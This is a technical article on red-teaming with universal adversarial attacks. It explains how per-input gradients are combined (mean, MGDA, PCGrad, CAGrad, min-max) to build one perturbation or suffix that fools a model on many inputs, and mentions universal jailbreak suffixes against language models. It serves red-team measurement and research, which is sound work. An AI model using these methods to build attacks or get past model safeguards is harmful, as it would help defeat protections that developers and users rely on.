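# Red-team attacks optimized over many prompts: what gradient conflict and agreement say about shared weaknesses

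## Attacking one prompt and attacking a distribution of prompts

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before a hostile user does. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines it for AI systems as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. To test a language model, which produces text in response to a written prompt, testers send prompts that might draw out a harmful or incorrect answer and record which ones do. Doing this by hand takes skilled people and a lot of time, which led to the development of automated methods, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).

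Automated red-teaming uses a program to search for attacks. In one common form, which *Active Attacks* (2025) traces to work by Perez and colleagues in 2022, an attacker language model writes candidate prompts and a classifier scores the responses. The largest effort of this kind is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker model by playing it against a population of defender models. An older form uses the target model's gradients to decide how to change a prompt. Wallace and colleagues note that this approach often requires full access to the target, and that its attacks have difficulty transferring to new models or settings.

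The gradient-based method has rivals as an attack, but it is interesting for measurement because it produces a vector for every prompt in a test set. Each vector is the direction in which the attack would have to change to do better on that prompt. When a tester wants one attack that works on many prompts, these vectors may point in similar or opposing directions. The question here is whether we can learn anything about the model from that pattern, and answering it requires some definitions.

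### Loss, and two different gradients

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired output. Its gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each adjustable number changes, and it points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Training adjusts the model's weights by moving them against the gradient to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input or whatever they have added to it, and follows that gradient to raise the loss.

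*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) uses both gradients to harden image classifiers against attack. Each round takes one step on the weights to lower the loss, then one step on an added pattern of pixel changes to raise it. Both steps use the same loss and images, but the first gradient measures how the loss changes with the weights, and the second measures how it changes with the pattern. Much of the research on gradient conflict concerns weights, so its results apply to attacks only by analogy.

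Many attacks on text choose a target output and lower the loss on it, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. Below, loss(x, d) always rises as the attack d gets closer to succeeding on input x. The per-input gradient gᵢ is then the direction of change in d that raises loss(xᵢ, d) fastest.

### One change per input, or one change for all

The classical attack treats each input separately:

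for each xᵢ, find the dᵢ that maximizes loss(xᵢ, dᵢ), with ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖dᵢ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on it. For an image, the size might be the largest change to any pixel, and for text it might be the number of added words. Without this limit, an attacker could replace the input with a different one.

The distribution problem allows only one change for everything:

find the single d that maximizes the average of loss(x, d) over inputs x from the distribution D, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

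D is the prompt distribution, the population of inputs the tester wants to make a claim about. The second problem is harder for the attacker. Any single d is also an allowed answer to each per-input problem, so at equal size the best shared change can match the individually fitted ones on average but never beat them.

Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, give a clear example of the gap between attacking one input and attacking many. A channel decoder recovers a transmitted message from a noisy signal. For one neural decoder and one code, at the best signal quality they tested, about one message in 50,000 failed without an attack. With changes limited to a thousandth of the signal's size, random changes raised the failure rate to one in 9,800, a single change shared by all signals raised it to one in 640, and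 changes fitted to each signal raised it to one in 26. The shared change did far more damage than random changes of equal size, so it must exploit something that many signals have in common, but it caused only a small fraction of the failures that the fitted changes did.

The idea of a shared attack is about ten years old. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one small pattern that changes an image classifier's label for almost any photograph it is added to. The pattern had to stay within a size limit, and its fooling rate, the share of images that change label, had to exceed a chosen threshold. Shafahi and colleagues replaced the threshold with the average loss, which gives the objective above. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the objective to text,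 replacing the pixel pattern with a short sequence of words. On one standard test of whether a sentence follows from another, their triggers cut a model's accuracy on one class of examples from 89.94% to 0.55%. In 2023 Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes, strings appended to a request, over several harmful requests at once. Those suffixes also worked on requests outside the search and on commercial models, as Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) recount in *SALSA*.

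### Why the sample needs a second sample

No tester can compute the average over a whole prompt distribution, which has no practical end. The search therefore uses N inputs drawn from it and maximizes the average over those. How far can the two averages differ? For a change d chosen in advance, Lei and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − η the gap is no larger than

C · √( log(4/η) / 2N ),

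where C is the largest value the loss can take. With losses between 0 and 1, a thousand inputs and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.047.

However, an attacker chooses d because it did well on the sampled inputs, so the bound does not apply to them, and some of that success may reflect their peculiarities. In the extreme case, N = 1, the distribution problem reduces to the per-input problem, and the attack may succeed on its one input and no others. The bound applies again if d is frozen and then tested on held-out inputs, which come from the same distribution but were not used to build the attack. In the image experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the fooling rates on the sampled and held-out inputs were almost equal, but this is not guaranteed for other models or smaller samples.

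The distribution the inputs come from also matters. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate estimates a population quantity, which has no definite meaning until the tester has specified the distribution of requests, the conditions of the attack and the criterion of success. A claim that a weakness is widespread depends on the same three specifications.

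### Shared and local weaknesses

A shared weakness is a failure that one attack of limited size triggers on a large share of held-out inputs. A local weakness is a failure that, within the same limit, only an attack fitted to one input or a small group can trigger. Suppose a tester attacks 100 held-out images. Fitted attacks cause errors on 90 of them, and the best single attack the tester can find causes errors on 60 of those 90. At that size limit, 60 images show a shared weakness, 30 show only local weaknesses, and no attack has yet worked on the other 10.

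In these definitions, success means the share of inputs that fail, not the average loss. The usual loss for classifiers has no upper limit, so a change can produce a high average loss by driving the loss on one image very high while fooling almost no others. Shafahi and colleagues therefore capped the loss on each image.

The findings also depend heavily on the size limit. Shafahi and colleagues report that earlier universal attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, used a size of 10 on the pixel scale, while attacks fitted to single images often do considerable damage at a size of 2. A tester who sets the limit at 2 may therefore find mostly local weaknesses in the same network where a tester who sets it at 10 finds a shared one. Both results can be correct, but they are hard to interpret unless the limit is reported with them.

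One successful shared attack is enough to establish a shared weakness, but "local" means only that nobody has found a shared attack that covers the input. A better search can therefore move an input from the local group to the shared one, but not back.

### Shared across what?

"Universal" can refer to prompts, to topics or to models, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

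An attack is shared across prompts if it works on new requests of the same general kind, put to the same model. Rajput and Subramanyam express this as the probability that a response violates the safety policy when the suffix is appended to a randomly drawn request.

Sharing across topics, or across kinds of bad behaviour, is a stronger property. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term universal jailbreak for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model, and the institute has found one for every system it has tested. That range can still be narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes a model for which the institute's team found such an attack in about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The attack that worked so quickly on the other categories evidently did not work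 on biology. Davies calls time a rough metric and attributes the difference to targeted investment by developers. This can include separate classifiers placed around the model, so part of the difference may come from these defences rather than the model itself.

Models share a weakness when an attack transfers, meaning that it is built on one model and also works on another. Lei and colleagues found that attacks built on one transformer-based decoder often worked on another, but worked much less well on classical decoders, which do not learn from data. A flaw can thus be common among models of similar design but rare in other models. It can also affect nearly every input to one model without appearing in any other model.

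Comparing per-input gradients from a single model gives direct evidence about whether prompts share weaknesses, and whether topics do if the sample spans several. It gives no evidence about other models unless someone computes the gradients on those models too.

### Two arrows

The standard way to compare two gradients is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖).

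The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, regardless of their lengths. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative. The paper applies this definition to gradients from training tasks, but it also works for gradients from inputs under attack.

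If the loss gradients on two inputs, g₁ and g₂, both have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, their cosine is −0.5, so they conflict. A small step of 0.1 along g₁ raises the loss on the first input by about 0.1 and lowers the loss on the second by about 0.05. But a step of the same length in the direction halfway between g₁ and g₂ raises both losses by about 0.05. The attack still makes progress on both inputs, though more slowly than it would on either alone. When two gradients have equal length, a small step can raise both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

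But if the eastward arrow is more than twice as long as the other, the average of the two leans so far east that following it lowers the second loss. This is called gradient domination, where one input determines the combined update. The cosine is still −0.5 because it ignores length.

Gradients agree when their cosine is clearly above what chance or a common target output would produce. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so even a small positive cosine may exceed chance. But if every attack aims at the same target output, the gradients may be similar for that reason alone.

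### Two readings of the same pattern

Suppose a tester has the gradients for a few hundred prompts and finds that some groups agree and others conflict. On one reading, agreement indicates a flaw that many inputs expose, while conflict indicates flaws that only a few inputs expose. Researchers already draw similar conclusions from successful attacks. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, take the existence of universal perturbations to show "systemic vulnerabilities" in a model, and Wallace and colleagues (2019) treated triggers as a tool for studying a model's global behaviour.

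*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) gives the best argument for looking at the separate gradients as well as their average. Averaging discards information about whether a solution relies on one pattern common to all the data or on several unrelated ones. The paper's example is two second-hand chess puzzle books, one with arrows printed on the diagrams and one with solutions written in by hand. A learner can solve the puzzles by following the arrows in one book and reading the handwriting in the other, or by learning chess. Either method will also solve further puzzles from the same two books, so a third book is needed to distinguish them.

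An attack that succeeds on 60% of held-out prompts may likewise exploit one flaw, or it may combine three tricks that each work on a separate fifth of the prompts. Held-out prompts from the same distribution contain the same three groups, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the success rate. We might be able to using the gradients for individual prompts, but Parascandolo and colleagues worked with gradients for weights, and experiments would need to test whether their argument holds for attacks.

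On the other reading, agreement and conflict are by-products of the optimization. Yu and colleagues say that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own", since the average still points the right way for the combined objective. The amount of conflict can also depend on the point in the search at which it is measured. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) studies an image classifier with an attack detector and reports cosines between two input gradients, one pushing toward misclassification and the other toward suppressing one of the detector's signals. On 1,000 unmodified images, the median cosine was −0.03 and 54% of the values were negative, roughly what chance would give. On 1,000 successfully attacked images, the median was −0.76 and 99.8% were negative. The case is only a parallel, because it involves two goals on one input rather than one goal on two inputs. Still, the model and the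 two goals were the same in both measurements, and a tester who looked only at the second would have reported a deep conflict.

Whether gradients appear to agree also depends on the statistic. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared the weight gradients that different phrasings of a task produce in training. The mean cosine was 0.54, which suggests agreement, yet the gradients had conflicting signs on 57–64% of the weights. These results are compatible. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 and opposite signs on half of their coordinates.

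If the gradients reflect the model's weaknesses, the cosines between them on one sample of inputs should help predict which held-out inputs a single attack will work on. If the gradients are by-products of the target output, the size limit and the stage of the search, the cosines should not improve that prediction once the tester has controlled for those factors.

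## How gradients from many inputs are combined into one attack

Building a shared attack for many inputs requires merging the gradients from each input at every step of the search. The formula that merges them is called the aggregation rule. The choice of rule can change both the attack and its success rate, even when the model and inputs stay the same.

Nearly all the rules share one outline. At each step the search computes the gradient gᵢ for every input in a batch and combines them into one update,

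u = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_N g_N.

It then adds a small multiple of u to the attack d and shrinks d back to the size limit if d exceeds it. The rules differ in how they choose the weights w, which some fix in advance and others compute from the losses or the gradients.

An example with two inputs and an attack made of only two numbers shows how the weights affect the result. Let the gradients be g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their lengths are 3 and 1.41, and their cosine is −0.71, so they conflict. If input 2 gets a share v of the weight and input 1 gets the rest, the combined direction is u = (1 − v)g₁ + vg₂. A small step along u changes the loss on input i at the rate gᵢ · u, which is 9 − 12v for input 1 and 5v − 3 for input 2. The loss on input 2 therefore rises only if v is above 60%, and the loss on input 1 rises only if v is below 75%. Any rule that sets v between 60% and 75% improves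 the attack on both inputs.

### The mean

The plain mean gives each of the N inputs' gradients the weight 1/N. It is the gradient of the average loss, so no small step of the same length raises that average faster than a step in its direction. Software can compute it in one pass, without computing a separate gradient for each input.

In the example the mean is (1, 0.5). Input 2 has 50% of the weight, which is too little: the loss on input 1 rises at a rate of 3 while the loss on input 2 falls at a rate of 0.5. For two conflicting gradients, the mean sets input 2 back exactly when

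‖g₂‖ < −cos(g₁, g₂) · ‖g₁‖.

Here the right-hand side is 2.12, which is above 1.41. If g₁ were half as long, (1.5, 0), the cosine would still be −0.71, but the mean gradient would help both inputs because neither gradient would be long enough to outweigh the other.

Yu and colleagues measure the imbalance with what they call gradient magnitude similarity,

Φ(g₁, g₂) = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²),

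which is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. It is 0.77 for the original pair and 0.998 for the pair with the shortened g₁.

With more inputs, the larger group can determine the direction of the mean gradient even when all the gradients have the same length. Suppose 70 inputs have the gradient (1, 0) and 30 have (−1, 0). The mean is (0.4, 0), and every step along it makes the attack worse on the 30. The usual progress curve doesn't reveal this, because the average loss still rises steadily. An attack built with the mean can succeed by working on a majority, and the final success rate doesn't show whether it failed on the other inputs because they were hard to attack or because the optimization favored the majority. A single long gradient that dominates the mean creates the opposite measurement problem, since it pulls the search toward a local weakness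 of one input.

### Capping the loss

The cap that Shafahi and colleagues placed on each image's loss deals with one form of domination and leaves the mean alone. The clipped loss is

min{ loss(x, d), β },

where β is a fixed cap. Once the loss on an input exceeds β, small changes to the attack no longer affect its clipped value, so its gradient becomes zero and the input drops out of the mean. In the example, if input 1 is above the cap, the update is half of g₂, or (−0.5, 0.5). This raises the loss on input 2 and lowers the loss on input 1, which rejoins the mean if it falls below the cap.

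The cap, β, affects how closely the clipped objective tracks the share of inputs that fail. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses a cap of 9 for image classifiers. With the standard cross-entropy loss, an image reaches this cap when the network gives its correct label a probability of about one in 8,000, usually long after the predicted label has changed. Until they reach the cap, images that the attack has already fooled still compete with those it hasn't for influence on the update. The cap also limits the loss, not the gradient, so an image below the cap can still dominate the update if its gradient is very large.

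### Weighting the worst-served inputs

Min-max weighting starts from a different goal. It looks for the attack whose lowest loss on any input is as high as possible, which amounts to putting all the weight on whichever input the attack currently affects least. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, found this unstable in its pure form, because the weight sits on one input at a time. They added a term that pulls the weights toward equality. Written for a loss that the attacker wants to raise, the problem is to

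choose d to maximize the minimum over w of Σ wᵢ loss(xᵢ, d) + (γ/2) Σ (wᵢ − 1/N)²,

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. A very large γ gives the mean, and γ = 0 gives the pure worst case. In practice the search alternates between one step on the attack and one on the weights.

Unlike the other rules that adjust their weights, min-max weighting needs the current losses. Suppose the loss is 2 on input 1 and 1 on input 2, with γ = 2. The best weights are then 25% and 75%, and the update is (0, 0.75), which helps the attack on input 2 and leaves the loss on input 1 unchanged. With γ = 0, the update would be g₂, and the loss on input 1 would fall at a rate of 3. If input 1 had the lower loss, the rule would shift weight toward it and harm the attack on input 2 even more than the mean does. Min-max weighting reaches a compromise, if at all, by shifting weight between inputs over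 many steps rather than within a single step.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 small images, dividing them into groups and building one perturbation for each group. For a GoogLeNet classifier and groups of ten, the mean fooled 59.0% of the images but fooled all ten in only 0.4% of the groups, close to the rate expected if each image were fooled independently. Min-max weighting fooled fewer images, 45.5%, but it fooled all ten in 2.4% of the groups, about sixty times the rate expected under independence. This trade-off between fooling more images and fooling more whole groups is common but not inevitable. On another network, LeNetV2, min-max weighting did better than the mean on both measures, fooling 82.9% of images compared with 72.0%, and 25.1% of whole groups compared with 8.9%.

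Wang and colleagues scored these perturbations on the images they had built them for, not on held-out ones.

The weights may be more useful to a tester than the attack. Wang and colleagues interpret a large final weight as a sign that an input is hard to attack, and among handwritten digits the large weights went to bold, clearly drawn ones. They tested this interpretation more carefully with one image and several classifiers. Four classifiers received weights in the same order as their accuracy under an equally weighted attack, which ranged from 41.1% for the hardest to attack to 0.07% for the easiest. However, a large weight shows only that the shared attack works poorly on an input. An attack fitted to that input alone might still succeed easily, which would mean the weakness is specific to that input.

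### Directions that help every input

The remaining rules work on the gradients and ignore the current losses. The oldest, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm or MGDA, comes from engineering design, where one shape may have to satisfy several criteria at once. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed how to construct a direction that improves all the criteria whenever one exists. Turned around for an attacker, it chooses the update that solves

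maximize over u: minᵢ (gᵢ · u) − ½‖u‖².

The first term is the smallest gain among the inputs, and the second keeps the update from growing without limit. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) gives the equivalent problem that programs solve, which is to find the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Finding the weights requires only the dot products gᵢ · gⱼ, which a tester also uses to compute cosines. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) used this property to apply the method to neural networks, where there are only a few gradients but each may have millions of entries.

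In the example, the weighted average is (3 − 4v, v), where v is the weight on input 2. Its squared length is smallest at v = 12/17, or about 71%, which gives the update (3/17, 12/17). Both losses then rise at the rate 9/17. In general, the losses for all inputs with positive weight rise at the same rate, and any other losses rise at least as fast.

To produce equal gains, the rule gives the most weight to the shortest gradients. If the gradients are all perpendicular, the weights are proportional to 1/‖gᵢ‖², so an input whose gradient is a tenth as long as another's gets a hundred times the weight. In the mean, the longest gradient dominates instead. A gradient can be short because the attack has barely begun to affect an input or because it can't affect that input any further, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

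MGDA stops when the shortest weighted average of the gradients is zero. At such a point, called Pareto-stationary, no small change improves every objective at once. For example, if the gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), weights of 25% and 75% cancel them exactly and the search ends. Following the mean gradient instead would keep improving the objective for input 1 while worsening it for input 2. A tester using MGDA may therefore miss a weakness shared by most inputs if the gradients of a few others conflict with theirs.

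Conversely, a direction that raises every loss at once is not evidence of a shared weakness. Such a direction always exists if no gradient in the batch is a weighted sum of the others, which is normal when there are far more adjustable numbers than inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 adjustable numbers, so twenty unrelated images will almost always have a common direction. Moving along it raises each loss at first, but the attack may reach its size limit before any image is misclassified, and it may have no effect on a twenty-first image.

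PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, changes the gradients before averaging them. For each pair with a negative cosine, it removes from one gradient the part that points against the other:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ.

Gradient pairs that do not conflict stay unchanged. In the example, g₁ becomes (1.5, 1.5), which is perpendicular to the original g₂, and g₂ becomes (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the original g₁. Their average, (0.75, 1.25), raises the loss on input 1 at a rate of 2.25 and on input 2 at a rate of 0.5. The effect is the same as raising input 2's share of the weight from 50% to 65%.

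With two gradients, the PCGrad update never conflicts with either one. With more, PCGrad corrects each gradient against the others in random order, and correcting for a third input can bring back a conflict with the second. PCGrad therefore cannot guarantee a conflict-free update in general, as Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) point out in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*. When two gradients are exactly opposed, the update is zero. For measurement, PCGrad's most useful property may be that it leaves gradients unchanged when they do not conflict. If PCGrad and the mean produce nearly the same attack, conflict between the gradients probably had little influence on the search.

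CAGrad, short for conflict-averse gradient descent, keeps the average loss as its goal but looks for a better route. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, start from the mean gradient ḡ and search a ball around it for the update whose smallest gain is largest:

maximize over u: minᵢ (gᵢ · u), with ‖u − ḡ‖ ≤ c‖ḡ‖.

At c = 0 the ball contains only the mean, and as c grows very large the direction approaches MGDA's. Liu and colleagues (2021) prove that for any c below 1 the method converges to a stationary point of the average loss. MGDA and PCGrad can instead stop at any Pareto-stationary point, depending on where they start.

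With c = 0.5, CAGrad gives (0.60, 0.90) in the example, and both losses rise. With c below about 0.32, the ball is too small to contain any update that raises both losses, so CAGrad, like the mean, lowers the loss on input 2, but by less. CAGrad's output is therefore hard to interpret without knowing c.

Hattler and colleagues build on another rule, ConFIG, which scales every gradient to length 1 and finds the direction that makes the same angle with each of them. In the example, this direction is (0.38, 0.92). Because the original lengths have no influence, an input with a gradient close to zero counts as much as any other, even if the gradient's direction is mostly numerical noise.

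The table compares the rules on the example. The updates differ in length, so the last two columns give the rates at which the losses change along a step of length 1.

| Rule | Weight on input 2 | Update | Loss on input 1 | Loss on input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | (1, 0.5) | +2.68 | −0.45 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 64% | (0.60, 0.90) | +1.68 | +0.27 |
| PCGrad | 65% | (0.75, 1.25) | +1.54 | +0.34 |
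| ConFIG (direction only) | 68% | (0.38, 0.92) | +1.15 | +0.54 |
| MGDA | 71% | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.73 | +0.73 |
| Min-max, losses 2 and 1 | 75% | (0, 0.75) | 0 | +1.00 |
| Clipped mean, input 1 over the cap | 100% | (−0.5, 0.5) | −2.12 | +1.41 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, input 2's gain rises and the average gain falls. All these rules except the mean and the clipped mean need a separate gradient or loss for each input, which takes extra computation. Researchers disagree about whether that computation is worthwhile for training a model, but it also gives a tester the individual gradients that the mean discards.

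### What the step does to the combination

Attacks on images usually use only the sign of the combined gradient, moving every pixel up or down by the same small amount, because this makes fast progress when the size limit applies to each pixel separately. In an experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, a classifier's accuracy fell from 95.2% on clean images to 42.6% under a universal perturbation built with plain gradient steps, and to 13.8% under one built with sign steps.

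But taking the sign of the combined update can remove the differences between aggregation rules. In the example, the mean, CAGrad, PCGrad, ConFIG and MGDA treat input 2 quite differently, but all five give updates with two positive entries. Their updates therefore have the same sign, (1, 1), and produce the same attack. A step in that direction raises the loss on input 1 and, to a first approximation, leaves the loss on input 2 unchanged. Hattler and colleagues describe a related problem in training, where the Adam optimizer mixes each new direction with past ones and rescales its entries. By default the new direction makes up only 10% of the mixture, so the final step can conflict with a gradient even when the new direction conflicts with none.

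Sign steps also lose information between batches. Liu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with two successive batch gradients:

(−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70) and (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01).

The signs of the two gradients are (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), which add up to (0, 2, 2, 0). The two largest components, 1.00 and 0.70, are lost because in each position the other gradient has a tiny component of the opposite sign. If the search adds the gradients before taking signs, it gets (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), and all four components are nonzero.

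Larger batches reduce this problem. Liu and colleagues found that successive gradients had low cosine similarity when batches were small and were steadier when batches were large. The fooling rate rose with batch size at first but fell when batches became too large. They attribute the fall to overfitting to the sampled images, by analogy with findings about training networks.

Stochastic gradient aggregation splits a large batch into small ones. A trial copy of the perturbation takes a step on each small batch, and the program adds up the gradients from these steps. The real perturbation then takes one step, using the sign of the total. A version that kept the trial copy's final position instead of adding up the gradients did markedly worse, so the benefit does not come merely from computing more gradients.

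Perturbations built from 10,000 ImageNet photographs were tested on 50,000 held-out ones. With momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, the average fooling rate over five networks was 95.9%, against 94.9% for the best earlier method. Without momentum, the average was 95.3%, compared with 92.8% for sign steps along the ordinary batch mean.

The differences were much larger with fewer images. With 500 photographs, the batch mean reached 63.0% on average and stochastic gradient aggregation reached 78.6%. On ResNet152, the deepest of the five networks, they reached 23.4% and 52.1%. A tester who used the batch mean on 500 images would have concluded that fewer than a quarter of held-out images share a weakness in that network, even though stochastic gradient aggregation found a perturbation from the same images that fools it on more than half. Language-model tests often use sample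 sizes closer to 500 than to 10,000, although attacks that replace whole words cannot take small sign steps and need a different search method.

### Unequal lengths rather than opposed directions

Rules designed for conflict would matter little if attack gradients seldom conflicted. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that the obstacle is domination. For direct evidence, they looked for one change to an image that would fool four image classifiers of different designs, each trained to resist attacks.

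The four models' gradients mostly agreed in direction, with average cosines from 0.34 to 0.44, but their lengths differed. Two had lengths of about 7, the third 4.3, and the fourth, from an EfficientNet, 1.0. MGDA therefore gave EfficientNet 53% of the weight. The resulting attack fooled EfficientNet on 56.1% of images but GoogLeNet on only 37.1%. It fooled all four models on 25.2%, compared with 28.2% for equal weights. When Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment with four networks of the same design, whose gradients had similar lengths, MGDA did better than equal weights, 32.5% to 28.2%.

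PCGrad supports their diagnosis. On the four different models it scored 28.25%, against 28.21% for equal weights, as one would expect when there is almost no conflict to remove. CAGrad reached 30.2%. The largest improvement came from a rule that uses information the others ignore, namely which goals the attack has already achieved. Bui and colleagues add a penalty to the MGDA problem,

Ω(w) = Σ wᵢ² + (Σ wᵢ)² / r,

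where both sums run over the achieved goals and r is the number still to be achieved. The penalty moves weight away from models that the attack already fools, without dropping them completely. This raised the share of images that fooled all four models to 38.0%.

The cosines compare different models on the same image, so they may not indicate how well one model's gradients agree across many inputs. Gradients from models trained on the same data may well agree more on one image than one model's gradients agree across images. For universal perturbations, Bui and colleagues report the lengths of the gradients but not the cosines, so their results show that some inputs dominate others but don't rule out conflict.

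In one group of eight images, the longest gradient was more than two million times as long as the shortest. In both groups described in detail, the images that the perturbation had fooled had long gradients and the others had much shorter ones. Averaging the gradients would therefore mostly push the perturbation toward fooling images it already fooled. MGDA favors short gradients, which in these groups happened to belong to the images not yet fooled.

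Their solver's imprecision helped. In the other group, an exact solution would have put over 90% of the weight on a single image if the gradients were perpendicular. The solver instead spread nearly all the weight over the five images on which the perturbation had not yet fooled the model.

They then built universal perturbations for groups of different sizes on one of these hardened classifiers. A perturbation almost never fooled a whole group, so they report the average percentage of images fooled:

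| Images per group | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 25.5 | 24.3 |
| Min-max | 50.1 | 33.7 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| MGDA | 43.8 | 35.9 | 31.4 | 28.8 | 26.8 |
| MGDA with the penalty | 48.0 | 39.3 | 35.0 | 31.8 | 30.1 |

Min-max weighting was the best rule for groups of four and the worst for groups of twelve or more, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain an image on which no perturbation of the allowed size can fool the model, and the rule keeps putting weight on that image. For at least 15% of the images in groups of twenty, the min-max perturbation failed but the one built with the penalty worked. A tester who had tried only min-max weighting would have classified those images as cases of local weakness, even though a single perturbation worked on them and on other images in their group.

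## Why one perturbation can work on many inputs

An aggregation rule can find a shared perturbation only if one exists. There is no obvious reason why a small change that makes a classifier fail on a photograph of a teapot should also make it fail on a photograph of a tiger, since the two images have little in common pixel by pixel.

The usual explanation is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and the surface between the regions is its decision boundary. A perturbation changes an image's label by moving the image across that boundary. One perturbation can work on many images if the boundary lies in a similar direction from each of them, or if it bends so that the same step crosses it near all of them. The per-input gradients have to agree in the first case but not in the second.

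### Normals to the decision boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016) looked for shared directions by computing, for each image x, the shortest perturbation r(x) that reaches the boundary. The shortest path to a smooth surface meets it at a right angle, so r(x) is normal to the boundary. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) says that in most networks r(x) also points in nearly the same direction as the per-input gradient, because the network is close to linear near a typical image. Findings about the normals therefore apply roughly to the gradients at the start of a search.

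The 2016 analysis scales each normal to length 1 and sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ].

The singular values of N measure how strongly its columns, the normals, concentrate along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Only one singular value is above zero if all the normals lie on one line, while the values decline slowly if the normals are unrelated. For CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the singular values fell much faster than for a matrix of random columns. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image's 150,000 or so pixel values.

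To test whether this subspace matters, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared three perturbations of length 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. A random vector fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images. A random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors fooled it on 38% of images not used to compute the subspace. A universal perturbation built by their search algorithm fooled it on 85%.

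So a random vector from the common subspace does almost four times as well as a random vector from the whole space. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, from 38% to 85%, to the algorithm's choice of a particular direction within the subspace. The optimized perturbation might also exploit something that the normals do not capture, and this comparison can't distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also tested the sum of the perturbations fitted to individual images, which did much worse than the optimized perturbation at comparable lengths.

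The perturbation lengths also show that a universal perturbation needs to align only slightly with the normal to an image's decision boundary. A random perturbation must have a length of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on a typical image. In theory, this length is about √d times the distance from the image to the boundary, where d is the number of pixel values, so the boundary is only about 50 away. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is 40 times that distance. If the boundary is flat, the perturbation crosses it whenever the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the normal is at least 1/40, or 0.025.

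Suppose two images have normals that each have a cosine of 0.025 with the universal perturbation and are otherwise unrelated. The cosine between the two normals is 0.025², or about 0.0006. Two random vectors in 150,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. A tester would therefore have to average over many pairs of images to detect the agreement that makes the shared attack possible, because it is too small to distinguish from chance in any single pair.

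The common subspace also explains why a small sample can be enough. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from 500 images fooled the network on more than 30% of held-out images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the sample missed at least half of them. We would expect this result if the normals for unseen classes lie in the same subspace as those for the sampled classes.

### What a common direction guarantees

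Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, turn this picture into a theorem. Let a(x) be an attack fitted to input x, and let u(x) be the same vector scaled to length 1. The second-moment matrix of the attack directions is

M = E[ u(x) u(x)ᵀ ],

where E is the average over the input distribution. The eigenvalues of M are never negative and always add up to 1. The largest, L, belongs to a unit eigenvector v, and it equals the average squared cosine between v and the attack directions. No other direction has a higher average. If all the attack directions lie on one line, L is 1. If they are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, L is 1/k.

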